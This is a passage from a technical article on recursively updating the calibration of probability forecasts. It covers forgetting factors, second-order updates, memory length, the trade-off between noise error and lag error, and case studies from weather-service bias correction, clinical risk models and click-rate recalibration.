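A second-order update scales each step by how much information the updater already has. It carries a 2 × 2 matrix H alongside the intercept and slope. With v for the pair (1, x), the updates are

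H ← λH + q(1 − q) × vv′

(intercept, slope) ← (intercept, slope) + H⁻¹ × (y − q)v

The matrix vv′ has 1 and x² on the diagonal and x in the other two cells. H is thus the Fisher information about the intercept and slope, with older observations discounted. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the steps shorter when there is more information.

Suppose λ is 0.98 and H has settled after a long run of calibrated forecasts, half at 30% and half at 70%. Its intercept cell is then 50 × 0.21 = 10.5, its slope cell is 50 × 0.151 = 7.54, and the other two cells are close to zero. Now an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen. After H is discounted by λ and the new information is added, the diagonal cells are again 10.5 and 7.54, and the other two are 0.18. Solving the two equations changes the intercept by −0.065 and the slope by −0.077, so the next raw forecast of 70% is adjusted to 67.2%.

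Here the intercept and slope both have a memory of 50 outcomes, whatever the forecasts are. The information per outcome, which varied so much in the table for the gradient step, cancels because it appears in both the expected step and H.

McCormick, Raftery and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification*, derive the recursion from Bayes' rule. Before each outcome, they divide the variance of the current estimate by λ, which is the same as multiplying H by λ. This leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it less certain. It also means they don't have to specify how each coefficient drifts and how the drifts are related, which for a large model would require guessing a whole matrix. They then combine this less certain estimate with the new outcome in a single Newton step, which uses a curve's local slope and curvature to move toward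 its minimum.

They used it to update all the coefficients of a model, not just a recalibration map. The model predicted which of 72,189 American children with appendicitis would have keyhole surgery, and the share of keyhole surgery rose from 6% in 1996 to 24% in 2002. An average of 512 such models, updated as the data came in, had a Brier score of about 0.14. This matched the best of 512 fixed models, chosen with hindsight, that included a separate term for each year. McCormick, Madigan and Raftery's *logistic.dma*, for the statistical programming language R, includes functions that process one observation at a time.

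The pair v can also be extended, for example with an indicator for a group of patients, which gives that group its own intercept. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, where event rates were 20% in one group and 80% in the other, maps that accounted for the group left the two groups' calibration errors more similar than maps based on the forecast alone.

A single Newton step is a poor approximation for rare events. Suppose every forecast is 2%, only the intercept changes, and the memory is 50 outcomes. H is then 50 × 0.0196 = 0.98. When an event happens, y − q is also 0.98, so the intercept rises by 1.0 and the next 2% forecast becomes 5.3%. Discounted counts with the same memory would give the exact answer, 4.0%. Fifty outcomes at 2% contain only one event on average, so the memory is too short for any method, but the Newton step adds to the error by overshooting.

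*Adaptive calibration of (u,v)-wind ensemble forecasts* (Pinson, 2012) adds the squared gradient to H instead of the information. In logistic recalibration this would mean adding (y − q)²vv′. The two agree on average when the forecasts are calibrated, but the squared gradient is noisier. For a 70% forecast, the squared gradient adds 0.49 to the intercept cell if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does, while the information adds 0.21 either way.

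The second-order update comes from recursive least squares, a control engineering method that revises a linear regression after each measurement. The original version has no forgetting (λ = 1). *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) explains that its uncertainty can only shrink, so it eventually adapts slowly and cannot track parameters that change. After 1,000 outcomes, a new one counts for about a thousandth of the estimate. The paper lists exponential forgetting as one of several remedies. Others reset the uncertainty from time to time, vary the forgetting rate, or forget only in the directions about which new data bring information. The last remedy is useful because λ keeps shrinking H even when the forecasts carry no information about the slope, which makes the steps grow.

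### Three measures of memory

The memory length, 1/w, is the total weight of all remembered outcomes when the newest has weight 1, since 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ). The half-life, ln 0.5/ln λ, is the age at which an outcome's weight has halved. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes whose plain average would be as noisy as the weighted average. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or (2 − w)/w.

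| Update weight w | Memory length | Half-life | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.5 | 39 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 34 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 199 |
| 0.004 | 250 | 173 | 499 |

The effective sample size is nearly twice the memory length because older outcomes, though each carries little weight, also help average out noise. With w = 0.02, the newest 50 outcomes carry 64% of the weight and the newest 99 carry 86%.

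The terms are easy to confuse. McCormick and colleagues use the name effective sample size for 1/(1 − λ), and Pinson calls the same quantity the effective number of observations. Both are memory lengths as defined here. Software adds another trap. The exponentially weighted functions in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, accept the update weight directly (alpha), or a half-life, a "span" equal to the effective sample size, or a "centre of mass" equal to the average age of the remembered outcomes, (1 − w)/w. A user who wants a memory of 50 outcomes and types 50 into the wrong field gets something else:

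| Setting | Update weight w | Memory length | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 1/50 | 0.020 | 50 | 99 |
| centre of mass = 50 | 0.020 | 51 | 101 |
| span = 50 | 0.039 | 25.5 | 50 |
| half-life = 50 | 0.014 | 73 | 144 |

### A sliding window instead

A sliding window weights a fixed number of recent outcomes equally and ignores the rest. A window of 99 outcomes is the natural comparison for an exponentially weighted update with w = 0.02, because both have the same noise and an average age of 49 outcomes.

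The window and the exponential average differ after an abrupt change. Fifty outcomes later, outcomes from before the change still have 49% of the weight in the window, compared with 36% in the exponential average. The two shares are about equal after 79 outcomes. After 99, the window gives no weight to outcomes from before the change, while the exponential average still gives them 14%.

Each outcome also affects a windowed estimate twice, when it enters the window and when it leaves. Suppose all the forecasts are 2% and the window holds two events, so the observed frequency is 2.0%. When the older event drops out, the frequency falls to 1.0% and the corrected forecasts halve, even though nothing relevant happened that day. With exponential weights, an event raises the estimate by two percentage points on arrival, twice as much as in the window, but the effect then fades by 2% per outcome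 without a second jump.

The moving window requires storing the forecasts and outcomes in it and refitting the intercept and slope as those data change. Pinson preferred a recursion to a three-month window partly because it needed less computation. He calibrated each of 4,560 grid points over Europe separately at every six-hourly lead time up to five days, which required about 91,000 sets of parameters. A three-month window would have held about 180 past forecasts for each set.

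Computing time matters much less for a single stream of probabilities. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) refitted logistic maps for advertising-click forecasts on 1.9 million outcomes at a time, and each fit took about 1.4 seconds on a small virtual machine. Privacy is probably now the stronger reason to avoid storing data. McCormick and colleagues point out that a hospital using their recursion can discard each patient's record after the update.

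### Starting up

A running bias that starts at zero stays too close to zero for a while, because after t outcomes the weights on the observed errors add up to only 1 − λᵗ and the starting value has the remaining λᵗ. With w = 0.02, the starting value still has 82% of the weight after ten outcomes and 50% after 34.

The standard start-up correction divides the estimate by 1 − λᵗ. Using w/(1 − λᵗ) as the update weight at step t gives the same result. For w = 0.02, this weight is 1 at the first outcome, 0.505 at the second, 0.109 at the tenth and 0.031 at the fiftieth, so the updater begins as a plain average and gradually becomes an exponential one. Discounted counts that start from zero apply the correction automatically, and pandas applies it by default through its "adjust" option. Snyder derives a similar pattern from theory, in which the best update weight changes with time in small samples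 and settles to a constant as data accumulate.

The correction is often a mistake in a calibration updater, because a bias of 0, or an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, is already a reasonable first guess about a forecaster. If the first forecast is 70% and the event doesn't happen, the correction sets the bias to −0.7 and turns the next 70% forecast into 0%. The correction makes sense when the starting value is arbitrary, as it is for average sales.

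The second-order update also has a start-up problem. If H starts at zero, it cannot be inverted after one outcome, because one forecast cannot determine two parameters. Pinson starts with parameters that leave the forecasts unchanged, updates only H until it can be inverted, and then begins to update the parameters. For logistic recalibration, this starts the parameter updates much too early. Suppose the first forecast was 70% and the second, at 30%, comes true. H can now be inverted, and with λ = 0.98 the first parameter update moves the intercept to 1.67 and the slope to −0.97, which turns the next raw 30% into 92%. McCormick and colleagues avoid this by fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the first third of their data and starting from there. Without such data, H can start at the value it would have after, for example, 50 outcomes of calibrated forecasts, which keeps the early steps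 small.

### Forgetting by the outcome or by the clock

All these recursions discount once per outcome, which works well if outcomes arrive at a steady rate. Suppose instead that a political forecaster has given probabilities for all 435 seats in the US House of Representatives, and the results arrive on one night. With w = 0.02, outcomes from before that night keep almost no weight. The last 50 seats processed carry 64% of the weight, and which seats those are depends on the order of the data file.

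Forgetting by calendar time removes the dependence on order. Let g be the time since the last update and h the half-life, in days or months. The updater multiplies n and k, or H, by 0.5^(g/h), then adds the new outcomes at full weight. With a half-life of one year, all the seats decided on one night count equally, and seats from the election two years earlier count a quarter as much. pandas supports this through its "times" option, with the half-life given in units of time.

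The running-bias formula can handle many outcomes from the same night if the updater keeps the total weight n and uses 1/n as the update weight w. Setting w to 1 − 0.5^(g/h) instead would leave out 434 of the 435 results, because g is zero for every outcome after the first on the same night.

McCormick and colleagues faced a mild version of this, because their hospital data gave only the month of each operation. They updated the model once a month, using all of that month's patients together. The effect of λ depends heavily on how often it is applied. A factor of 0.99 applied once a month has a half-life of 69 months. Applied after every patient, it would have a memory of 100 patients, which is less than four days of their data.

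Liu's study of click forecasts provides the best evidence that time can matter more than the number of outcomes. Liu used ten days of advertising data from 2014 and three models that predicted whether a user would click. For each test day, Liu fitted a logistic or isotonic recalibration map to a window of hours just before it, then checked whether the map reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed click rates. Liu ran 36 tests for each window length and repeated them with three separately trained versions of the models.

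| Data for the recalibration map | Typical number of outcomes | Tests in which recalibration made calibration worse (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 hour | 93,000 | 15 to 18 |
| Last 6 hours | 740,000 | 13 to 17 |
| Last 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Last 12 hours, random sample | 93,000 | 4 to 7 |
| Last 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9 to 11 |

The random sample from 12 hours was as small as the one-hour window but achieved 88% of the improvement that the full 12 hours gave over that window. With 93,000 outcomes, the noise in an intercept and slope is negligible by the usual formulas, so the one-hour window must have failed for another reason. Liu suggests that hourly shifts in the click rate affect all the outcomes in an hour, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of hours than to the number of outcomes. An updater with a memory of 93,000 outcomes would have had the same weakness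 as the one-hour window.

The evidence is limited because Liu tested windows with equal weights, not exponential ones, and the data cover ten days on one advertising platform. The 24-hour window did worse than the 12-hour one, but Liu could not separate the effect of older data from the effect of including night-time hours. Forgetting by calendar time alone also treats 435 results from one night as if they were independent. An updater can allow for that by scaling down each outcome's contribution to n and k, or to H and the step, when many arrive together.

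Discounting outcomes by elapsed time is risky in quiet periods because n shrinks even if nothing has changed. With a half-life of one month, six months without an outcome reduce n to 1/64 of its value. An n of 50 falls to 0.8, so the next outcome supplies more than half of the estimate.

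## Choosing the memory length: noise error against lag error

Shortening an updater's memory reduces the influence of outdated outcomes but leaves it with fewer effective outcomes. The best memory length depends on how fast the base forecaster's calibration changes and how noisy each outcome is. If the change follows a simple random pattern, the best update weight has an exact formula.

### The error of the next forecast

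Suppose a base forecaster keeps predicting 70% while the true frequency of the events, called the level, changes over time. Between outcomes, the level takes a random step with mean zero and variance q. Each outcome varies randomly around the level with variance s. For a yes-or-no outcome at level p, s is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7. The updater tracks the level with a running average that moves a fraction w of the way toward each new outcome.

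The error is the updater's estimate minus the level. When an outcome arrives, the update keeps a share 1 − w of the old error and adds w times the chance deviation of the outcome. The level then takes its next step, which the estimate has no way to anticipate. So

new error = (1 − w) × old error + w × chance deviation − step

The three parts are independent, so their variances add. After many outcomes the variance of the error, V, stops changing, which means

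V = (1 − w)²V + w²s + q

Solving for V gives the mean squared error of the next forecast:

V = (q + w²s) / (w(2 − w))

The part that contains s is the noise error, ws/(2 − w), which is about ws/2 when w is small. The part that contains q is the lag error, q/(w(2 − w)), or about q/(2w). Doubling w therefore roughly doubles the noise error and halves the lag error. Setting the derivative of V to zero shows that V is lowest when

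w²/(1 − w) = q/s

For small w, this is approximately w = √(q/s), the typical size of a step divided by the typical random deviation of an outcome.

Suppose the level moves by about 0.5 percentage points per outcome. Random steps partly cancel, so the level moves about 5 points over 100 outcomes and 16 points over 1,000. (A random walk would eventually leave the range from 0 to 100%, but the formula only needs the model to hold over a few memory lengths.) Then q is 0.005² = 0.000025, and the best w is √(0.000025/0.21), or about 0.011. The table gives the square roots of the errors, in percentage points, so the squares of the noise and lag columns add.

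| Update weight w | Memory length | Noise error | Lag error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Even the best weight leaves a typical error of 4.8 points, about as far as the level moves over one memory length (0.5 × √91 ≈ 4.8). An uncorrected forecaster who started out perfectly calibrated would become as inaccurate as the updater after about 91 outcomes.

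The error changes slowly near its minimum. A weight w that is twice or half the best value raises the mean squared error by 25% and the typical error by 12%. A weight four times too large or too small raises the typical error by 46%. Because the best w is proportional to the size of the steps, misjudging that size by a factor of two also raises the mean squared error by only 25%.

V adds to the Brier score. In this example, a forecaster who always knew the level would score 0.210. The updater scores 0.212 with the best weight and 0.216 with either w = 0.05 or w = 0.002. Choosing w well lowers the score by about 0.003 or 0.004 here, much less than the 0.013 of miscalibration in the overconfident forecaster's 100 forecasts.

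### Muth, Kalman and Widrow

John Muth derived the same weight in economics in 1960. Milton Friedman had proposed, with an informal justification, that people forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income. Muth asked what kind of income series would make this the best possible forecast. His answer, restated in QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, was a random walk plus independent noise, which is the model above. The same average is then the best forecast at every horizon, because the random walk's future steps are unpredictable. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that the result was already implicit in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

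The lecture derives it with the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter carries an estimate of the level and the variance V of that estimate. At each outcome it does three things:

1. It computes the gain, V/(V + s), and moves the estimate that share of the way toward the outcome.
2. It lowers the variance to Vs/(V + s), because the outcome brought information.
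3. It adds q to the variance, because the level is about to move.

After many outcomes the gain settles at the constant w that satisfies w²/(1 − w) = q/s. In the lecture's example, the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The lecture's code prints a gain of 0.181 and a variance of 5.52, matching the formulas above.

In the Kalman filter, a forgetting factor also implies a rate of drift. Dividing the variance by λ at each step, as McCormick and colleagues do in their dynamic logistic regression, has the same steady state as adding q = w²s/(1 − w). Setting λ to 0.98 for a forecaster who says 70% therefore assumes that the level drifts as a random walk, typically by about 0.9 percentage points per outcome or 9 points over 100 outcomes, which is faster than most forecasters' calibration changes.

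Muth's rule is the best of all forecasts if the steps and the noise are normally distributed. Otherwise, it is the best forecast that is a weighted sum of past outcomes. Yes-or-no outcomes are not normal, and their variance changes with the level, though it only falls from 0.24 to 0.16 as the level rises from 60% to 80%.

Adaptive filters, which adjust their coefficients after each sample of a signal, for example to cancel echoes on a telephone line, have the same trade-off. In *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) found that the error from noisy adjustments grows in proportion to the speed of adaptation, while the error from lag shrinks in inverse proportion. The sum of the two errors is lowest at the speed that makes them equal, as in the table's row for w = 0.011.

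In their analysis, both errors also grow in proportion to the number of coefficients, so extra coefficients raise the total error without changing the best speed, as long as they all drift alike. *A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (2013) gives a tracking error of the same form for a newer filter, with the drift variances of all the coefficients added together. The coefficients of a recalibration map often don't drift alike. In the Netherlands, the slope of EuroSCORE II stayed near 1 while its intercept varied, so the slope would have needed a longer memory than the intercept, if it needed updating at all.

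### Steady drift and sudden jumps

A steady trend behaves differently from random steps because nothing cancels. If the level moves by d at every outcome, the estimate falls behind until the gap is so large that each update makes up exactly d. Each update closes a share w of the gap, so the gap settles at d/w. The mean squared error is then about

d²/w² + ws/2

and it is lowest when w is the cube root of 4d²/s. At that weight the noise error is twice the squared lag, so Widrow's equality holds for random steps but not for a trend.

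*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a running estimate of a base rate that drifts by at most δ per step. Its bound on the average error contains a noise term, σ√w, and a lag term, δ/w. Their sum is smallest at w = (2δ/σ)^(2/3), which is again the cube root of 4δ²/σ².

A jump of size J leaves a gap that each later outcome multiplies by 1 − w, so the squared gaps add up to about J²/(2w). With one such jump every N outcomes, the average squared error is about J²/(2wN) + ws/2, which is lowest at w = J/√(Ns). Random steps with variance J²/N have the same best weight.

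The table compares three ways in which a level near 70% might change by 10 points over 1,000 outcomes.

| Change over 1,000 outcomes | Best w | Memory length | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift of 0.01 points per outcome | 0.0058 | 174 | 3.0 |
| One jump of 10 points | 0.0069 | 145 | 3.8 |
| Random steps that typically add up to 10 points | 0.0069 | 145 | 3.8 |

The best memory is nearly the same in all three cases, so a rough idea of how far the calibration moves over a given number of outcomes is usually enough to choose w, even if its path is unknown. But after a jump, the forecasts are off by the full 10 points at first and still off by about 5 points 100 outcomes later, while under steady drift the error stays close to its average.

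Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a bound that holds for any path. For a running average it says that the total squared error over T outcomes is at most

(starting error)²/w + wsT/(2 − w) + W/w²

where W is the sum of the squared changes in the level. The three terms cover the start, the noise and the lag. A jump of 10 points adds 0.01 to W, but the same change spread over 1,000 equal steps adds only 0.00001. If the start is exact, a slightly simplified version of the bound is lowest when w is the cube root of 2W/(sT). For steady drift that is about 20% below the best weight, because the simplification doubles the noise term.

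Khodadadian also shows that with normally distributed noise, over a wide range of W, no estimator can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it sees all the future outcomes. The constants are far apart, with a factor of 2 in the guarantee and 1/4096 in the lower bound, so the result shows how the error grows with T and W but is of little use for estimating its size in a particular application.

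A bound that covers every path has to allow for a level that always moves in the same direction. In the example with steps of 0.5 points, the bound's lag term is about 180 times the actual lag error, and the cube-root rule gives w = 0.062 instead of 0.011, which raises the typical error from 4.8 points to 8.3. The cube-root rule is a poor choice for someone who expects the level to wander in both directions. Other guarantees, which measure drift by path length (the total distance the level travels), have the same weakness.

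### Rare events, gradient steps and clustered outcomes

An updater usually corrects the intercept on the logit scale, where the formulas stay the same but s changes. One outcome provides information p(1 − p) about the intercept, so it measures the intercept with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). When the intercept moves in random steps, the best weight is then about the typical step in logits times √(p(1 − p)).

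A step of 0.5 points at 70% is 0.024 in logits, which gives the same best weight as before, 0.011. With the same step in logits, the best weight would be 0.007 for forecasts of 90% and 0.0033 for forecasts of 2%. A weight of 0.0033 corresponds to a memory of about 300 outcomes, which at 2% would contain only about six events. Rare events need a longer memory, but the longer memory still contains fewer of them to learn from.

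The intercept EuroSCORE needed in Britain fell steadily, by about 0.072 a year. With mortality around 3.5%, s is about 30. National data cover about 30,000 operations a year, so the drift is 0.0000024 per operation and the best w is about 0.00009, a memory of roughly 11,000 operations, or four months. For a single hospital with 1,000 operations a year, the best w is about 0.0009, a memory of about 1,100 operations, or 13 months. At the best weight, the typical error in the intercept is about 0.05 nationally and 0.14 in the hospital, so the hospital's corrected odds would typically be off by about 15%.

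Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, analyse updates by gradient steps. The long-run error has a noise term proportional to the step size and a drift term inversely proportional to the square of the step size. These are the noise and lag terms for steady drift, with w replaced by the share of the gap that each step closes.

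When outcomes come in clusters, the noise error is larger than the formula predicts. Khodadadian gives an exact result for noise in which neighbouring deviations have correlation c, deviations two apart c², and so on. The noise error is larger by a factor of (1 + (1 − w)c)/(1 − (1 − w)c), which is 2.9 for w = 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5. The best w for random steps is divided by the square root of such a factor, here 1.7, and the best w for steady drift by its cube root, 1.4.

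With a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 28. A disturbance then lasts about 20 outcomes, not much less than the memory of 50, so the updater partly follows it as if it were drift. Hourly shifts in click rates probably had this effect on the one-hour windows in Liu's advertising study.

### The price when nothing changes

If the level never moves, q is zero and the best weight is zero. Keeping a positive weight then adds noise error indefinitely. This error raises the Brier score by ws/(2 − w), or 0.0021 for w = 0.02 and forecasts of 70%. It raises log loss by about w/4 per estimated parameter, whatever the event rate. The w/4 comes from the 1/(2n) increase in log loss for estimating one parameter, with the effective sample size, (2 − w)/w, in place of n.

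A weight of 0.02 therefore adds 0.005 to the log loss per forecast for each parameter, or about 50 over 10,000 forecasts. If nothing drifts, a plain average of all past outcomes is better. It would add about 4.6 over the same forecasts, because its error shrinks as outcomes accumulate.

Whether updating is better than leaving the forecaster alone depends on how miscalibrated it is. With w = 0.02, the updater's noise error at 70% is 4.6 points, so a forecaster that is steadily 3 points too high is better left uncorrected. With w = 0.002, the noise error is 1.4 points, and the correction would be worth making.

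*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* shows this drawback in its scenario with a constant event rate, where updating did worse than not updating. Each of 600 simulated data sets had 10,000 patients for developing the original model, which predicted survival from age, a continuous risk factor, a second illness and a treatment. New data then arrived for five quarters, while the event rate stayed at 5% a year.

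Updating did worse because it relied on fewer events. The original model was fitted to about 500 events, which gives its log event rate a standard error of about 0.045. A quarter of new data on the same number of patients contains about 125 events, which gives a standard error of 0.09. In another version of the simulation, 1,000 new patients joined each month, and those who joined later had less follow-up. A quarter then contained only about 25 events, which gives a standard error of 0.2. Because there was no drift, recalibrating on the newest quarter only replaced a good estimate of the event rate with a worse one.

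In two other scenarios the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year or rose to 8%. The fall to 2% shifts the log event rate by about 0.9 in total, or 0.23 a quarter, far more than the noise in a quarter's data from the larger cohort. In that cohort, updating every quarter kept the calibration intercept closest to zero, and the quarterly methods finished within 0.02 of each other. A model recalibrated or refitted only once was well calibrated only at some times.

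All methods, including no updating, had similar Brier scores in these two scenarios. With quarterly risks of about 1%, forecasts that are too high by a factor of 2.5 add well under 0.0001 to the average squared error. For rare events, log loss or a direct comparison of expected and observed events is a better guide for choosing w.

The simulations also included a Bayesian update that used the previous estimates as a prior and widened it each quarter by a forgetting factor. Its performance was about the same for any factor from 0.50 to 0.99, but the factor applied only to the effects of the predictors. The overall event rate, which was what drifted, got a fresh, vague prior every quarter, so its memory was effectively one quarter whatever the factor. The similar performance therefore does not show that the choice of memory is unimportant.

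The results were less clear on real data. The same study applied the methods to a model of death from COVID-19, using the records of a million British adults in five periods of about three months each. After each period the researchers updated the model and tested it on the next. The table gives the calibration intercept, where zero is ideal and a positive value means more deaths than forecast.

| Test period | No updating | New intercept each period | Refit each period | Bayesian update |
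|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The intercept of 3.16 is entirely lag error. The updater had adjusted the model to a period with few deaths, and when the winter wave followed, deaths ran at roughly 24 times the forecast rate. The original model was off by less than a factor of two because it dated from the first wave, which happened to resemble the winter. The refitted and Bayesian models did better in the winter probably because they also used current regional case rates, which the original model lacked. When the level rises and falls within a few months, a predictor that moves with it can help more than any choice of memory length. In the last period, the original model had the best intercept.

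### The weather service's 2%

Since 2006, the US weather service has applied its decaying average to ensemble forecasts, which combine many runs of a model from slightly different starting conditions. *Bias Correction For Global Ensemble Forecast* (2012) reports that the method covers 35 variables, such as temperature and wind. The service keeps a running estimate of the bias for each grid point and lead time and subtracts it from the forecast.

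In *The Trade-off in Bias Correction between Using the Latest Analysis/Modeling System*, Cui, Toth and colleagues tested weights of 1%, 2% and 10%. They started each running bias from a 30-day average of past errors and updated it daily. The 2% weight did best for most regions and seasons. They then tested it on a year of forecasts from March 2004 against a benchmark, the average error over the 31 days centred on the forecast date. No real forecaster could use this benchmark because it includes errors from after that date.

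In the first week, the corrected forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface (a standard measure of the flow about 5.5 km up) were nearly as accurate as the benchmark. In the second week, the correction increased the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. An older, frozen version of the model had about 50% more error at short range, but 25 years of its past forecasts were available for estimating its bias. After day 10, its corrected probability forecasts were more accurate than those of the current model. The current model therefore lost its advantage at the lead times where the noise in a 50-day memory was largest.

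The formula explains the dependence on lead time, because the best w is the size of the daily steps in the bias divided by the size of the random forecast errors, which grow with lead time. If the bias moves each day by about 2% of a typical random error, the best weight is about 2%. If the random errors are twice as large and the bias moves as before, the best weight is about 1%. Hamill (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, gives much the same explanation and adds that at short lead times the bias may follow quickly changing conditions such as soil moisture.

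Cui, Lou and colleagues, in *Post Processing Methods*, compared weights of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Weights of 2% and 5% did better up to day 5, and weights of 1% and 2% did better after day 6. Only 2% was in both groups, which largely explains why a service that wanted one weight for everything chose it. Zhu and Cui (2013), in *Optimum Usage of Prior Forecast Information for Bias Correction*, say that the ideal weight depends on lead time, variable, season and region, and that surface temperature is sensitive to memory length but surface wind is not.

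Glahn, in *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, tested four weights on a different product, station forecasts that already came from regressions on weather-model output. The data covered 1,319 stations in the United States from January 2011 to May 2012, with lead times up to 11 days. For temperature, the largest weight, 10%, reduced the average bias most. But in the cool season, at lead times beyond six days, weights of 7.5% and 10% gave larger absolute errors than no correction. Only 2.5% and 5% improved the absolute error consistently.

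Average bias mostly reflects lag, because the noise in the correction is positive as often as negative and cancels out over a season. Anyone who chooses w by average bias, or from a calibration plot over a long period, will therefore choose a weight that is too large. Absolute error includes both lag and noise.

Glahn also followed the correction at one station, Appleton in Minnesota. In March the 48-hour forecasts were too warm, and with a weight of 10% the correction reached −5.0°F. He left out the summer, so the test resumed in October with the March correction in place. The October forecasts were too cold for several days, and the correction climbed to +2.5°F, but by then the forecasts were no longer too cold. With a weight of 2.5% the correction stayed between about −2°F and zero.

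Hamill found that the error depended only slightly on the weight, as the formula predicts for weights near the minimum. He chose a weight for each lead time using forecasts from 2000 to 2018 and tested it on those from 2019. The corrected forecasts three days ahead were nearly as accurate as uncorrected ones one day ahead. Regressions fitted to the whole 19 years had a slight warm bias in 2019, which the decaying average mostly avoided. But beyond about a day ahead the regressions had lower root-mean-square errors, so they gained more from the long record than they lost to lag.

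Most probability forecasters need a weight smaller than 2% because yes-or-no outcomes are noisy. A temperature forecast shows its bias in every error, whereas a single yes-or-no outcome with a true probability of 70% has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points.

### Setting the weight from past data

Past forecasts and outcomes can show which weight would have worked. The simplest method is to replay them:

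1. Put the forecasts and outcomes in time order, with the date on which each outcome became known, and let the updater use an outcome only from that date on. A replay that uses late outcomes too early favours large weights.
2. Set aside the most recent fifth or so of the record.
3. Run the updater over the rest with a range of weights that rise by factors of two, such as 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.064. Start every run from an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Include a weight of zero, meaning no updating, and a single correction that stays fixed.
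4. Score each corrected probability against its outcome with log loss, and plot the average against the weight.
5. Choose a weight from the middle of the flat part of the curve. If no updating or the fixed correction scores about as well, choose that, because it is simpler and the forecasts won't change without reason.
6. Score the chosen weight once on the data set aside, against no updating and the fixed correction.

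Finer steps would add little. By a rough calculation for the 70% example, it takes between several hundred and 1,000 outcomes to tell a weight of 0.011 from one of 0.05 by their Brier scores, and several thousand to tell 0.011 from 0.02. A curve from a few hundred outcomes is mostly noise, and its lowest point can lie almost anywhere. With so little data, it is better to guess how far the calibration moves in a year and use the formulas.

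The other method estimates q directly. Lang shows that in Muth's model successive changes in the series have a correlation of −s/(q + 2s), while changes further apart have none. For single yes-or-no outcomes this is useless, because in the 70% example the correlation is −0.49997 with drift and −0.5 without it. Averages over blocks of outcomes make the drift visible. The difference between the average forecast errors of two neighbouring blocks, each with n outcomes, has a variance of about

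2s/n + 2nq/3

The first term is the variance due to chance, and the second is the variance due to drift. Suppose the averages of successive blocks of 250 outcomes typically differ by 7.6 percentage points. Chance alone would make them differ by √(2 × 0.21/250), or 4.1 points. Dividing the excess variance, 0.0058 − 0.0017, by 2 × 250/3 gives q = 0.000025. With s = 0.21, the weight √(q/s) is 0.011.

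Ten blocks, or 2,500 outcomes, provide only nine differences, so this estimate of q could easily be wrong by two thirds. The weight would then be between about 0.006 and 0.014, which is close enough to the best value to add little error. If the blocks differ by no more than chance predicts, the record contains no evidence of drift, and the best choice is a fixed correction or a very small weight.

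Both methods assume that drift will continue at its past pace. A quick check is to replay the first and second halves of the record separately. If the best weights for the two halves differ by a factor of four or more on a long record, the pace of drift varies, and it is safer to run several memories side by side than to choose one.

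## Shrinking toward a prior while forgetting

An updater with a short memory follows changes quickly, but its estimates rest on few effective outcomes. Shrinkage reduces the resulting noise by pulling the estimated correction toward a prior, the correction the user would apply before seeing any outcomes. The usual prior for a calibration updater is an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, which leave the forecast unchanged. However, a plain forgetting factor discounts the prior along with the old outcomes.

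### A prior counted in outcomes

A Gaussian prior adds a penalty to the log loss, so the updater minimises

total log loss + intercept²/(2a²) + (slope − 1)²/(2b²)

Here a and b are standard deviations for how far the user expects the intercept to lie from 0 and the slope from 1. The prior contributes information 1/a² about the intercept and 1/b² about the slope. These are on the same scale as the Fisher information in the outcomes, so the user can express the prior's strength as a number of outcomes. With a = 0.3 the prior's information about the intercept is 11.1, as much as 53 outcomes forecast at 70%. After 53 such outcomes the estimated intercept is about halfway between 0 and the estimate from the outcomes alone, and after 500 it is 90% of the way there. In the second-order update, starting the diagonal of the information matrix H at 1/a² and 1/b² has the same effect.

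For probability bins, the prior is a set of pseudo-counts, or imaginary past outcomes. A user who trusts the raw forecast might start the 70% bin with 14 hits in 20 forecasts.

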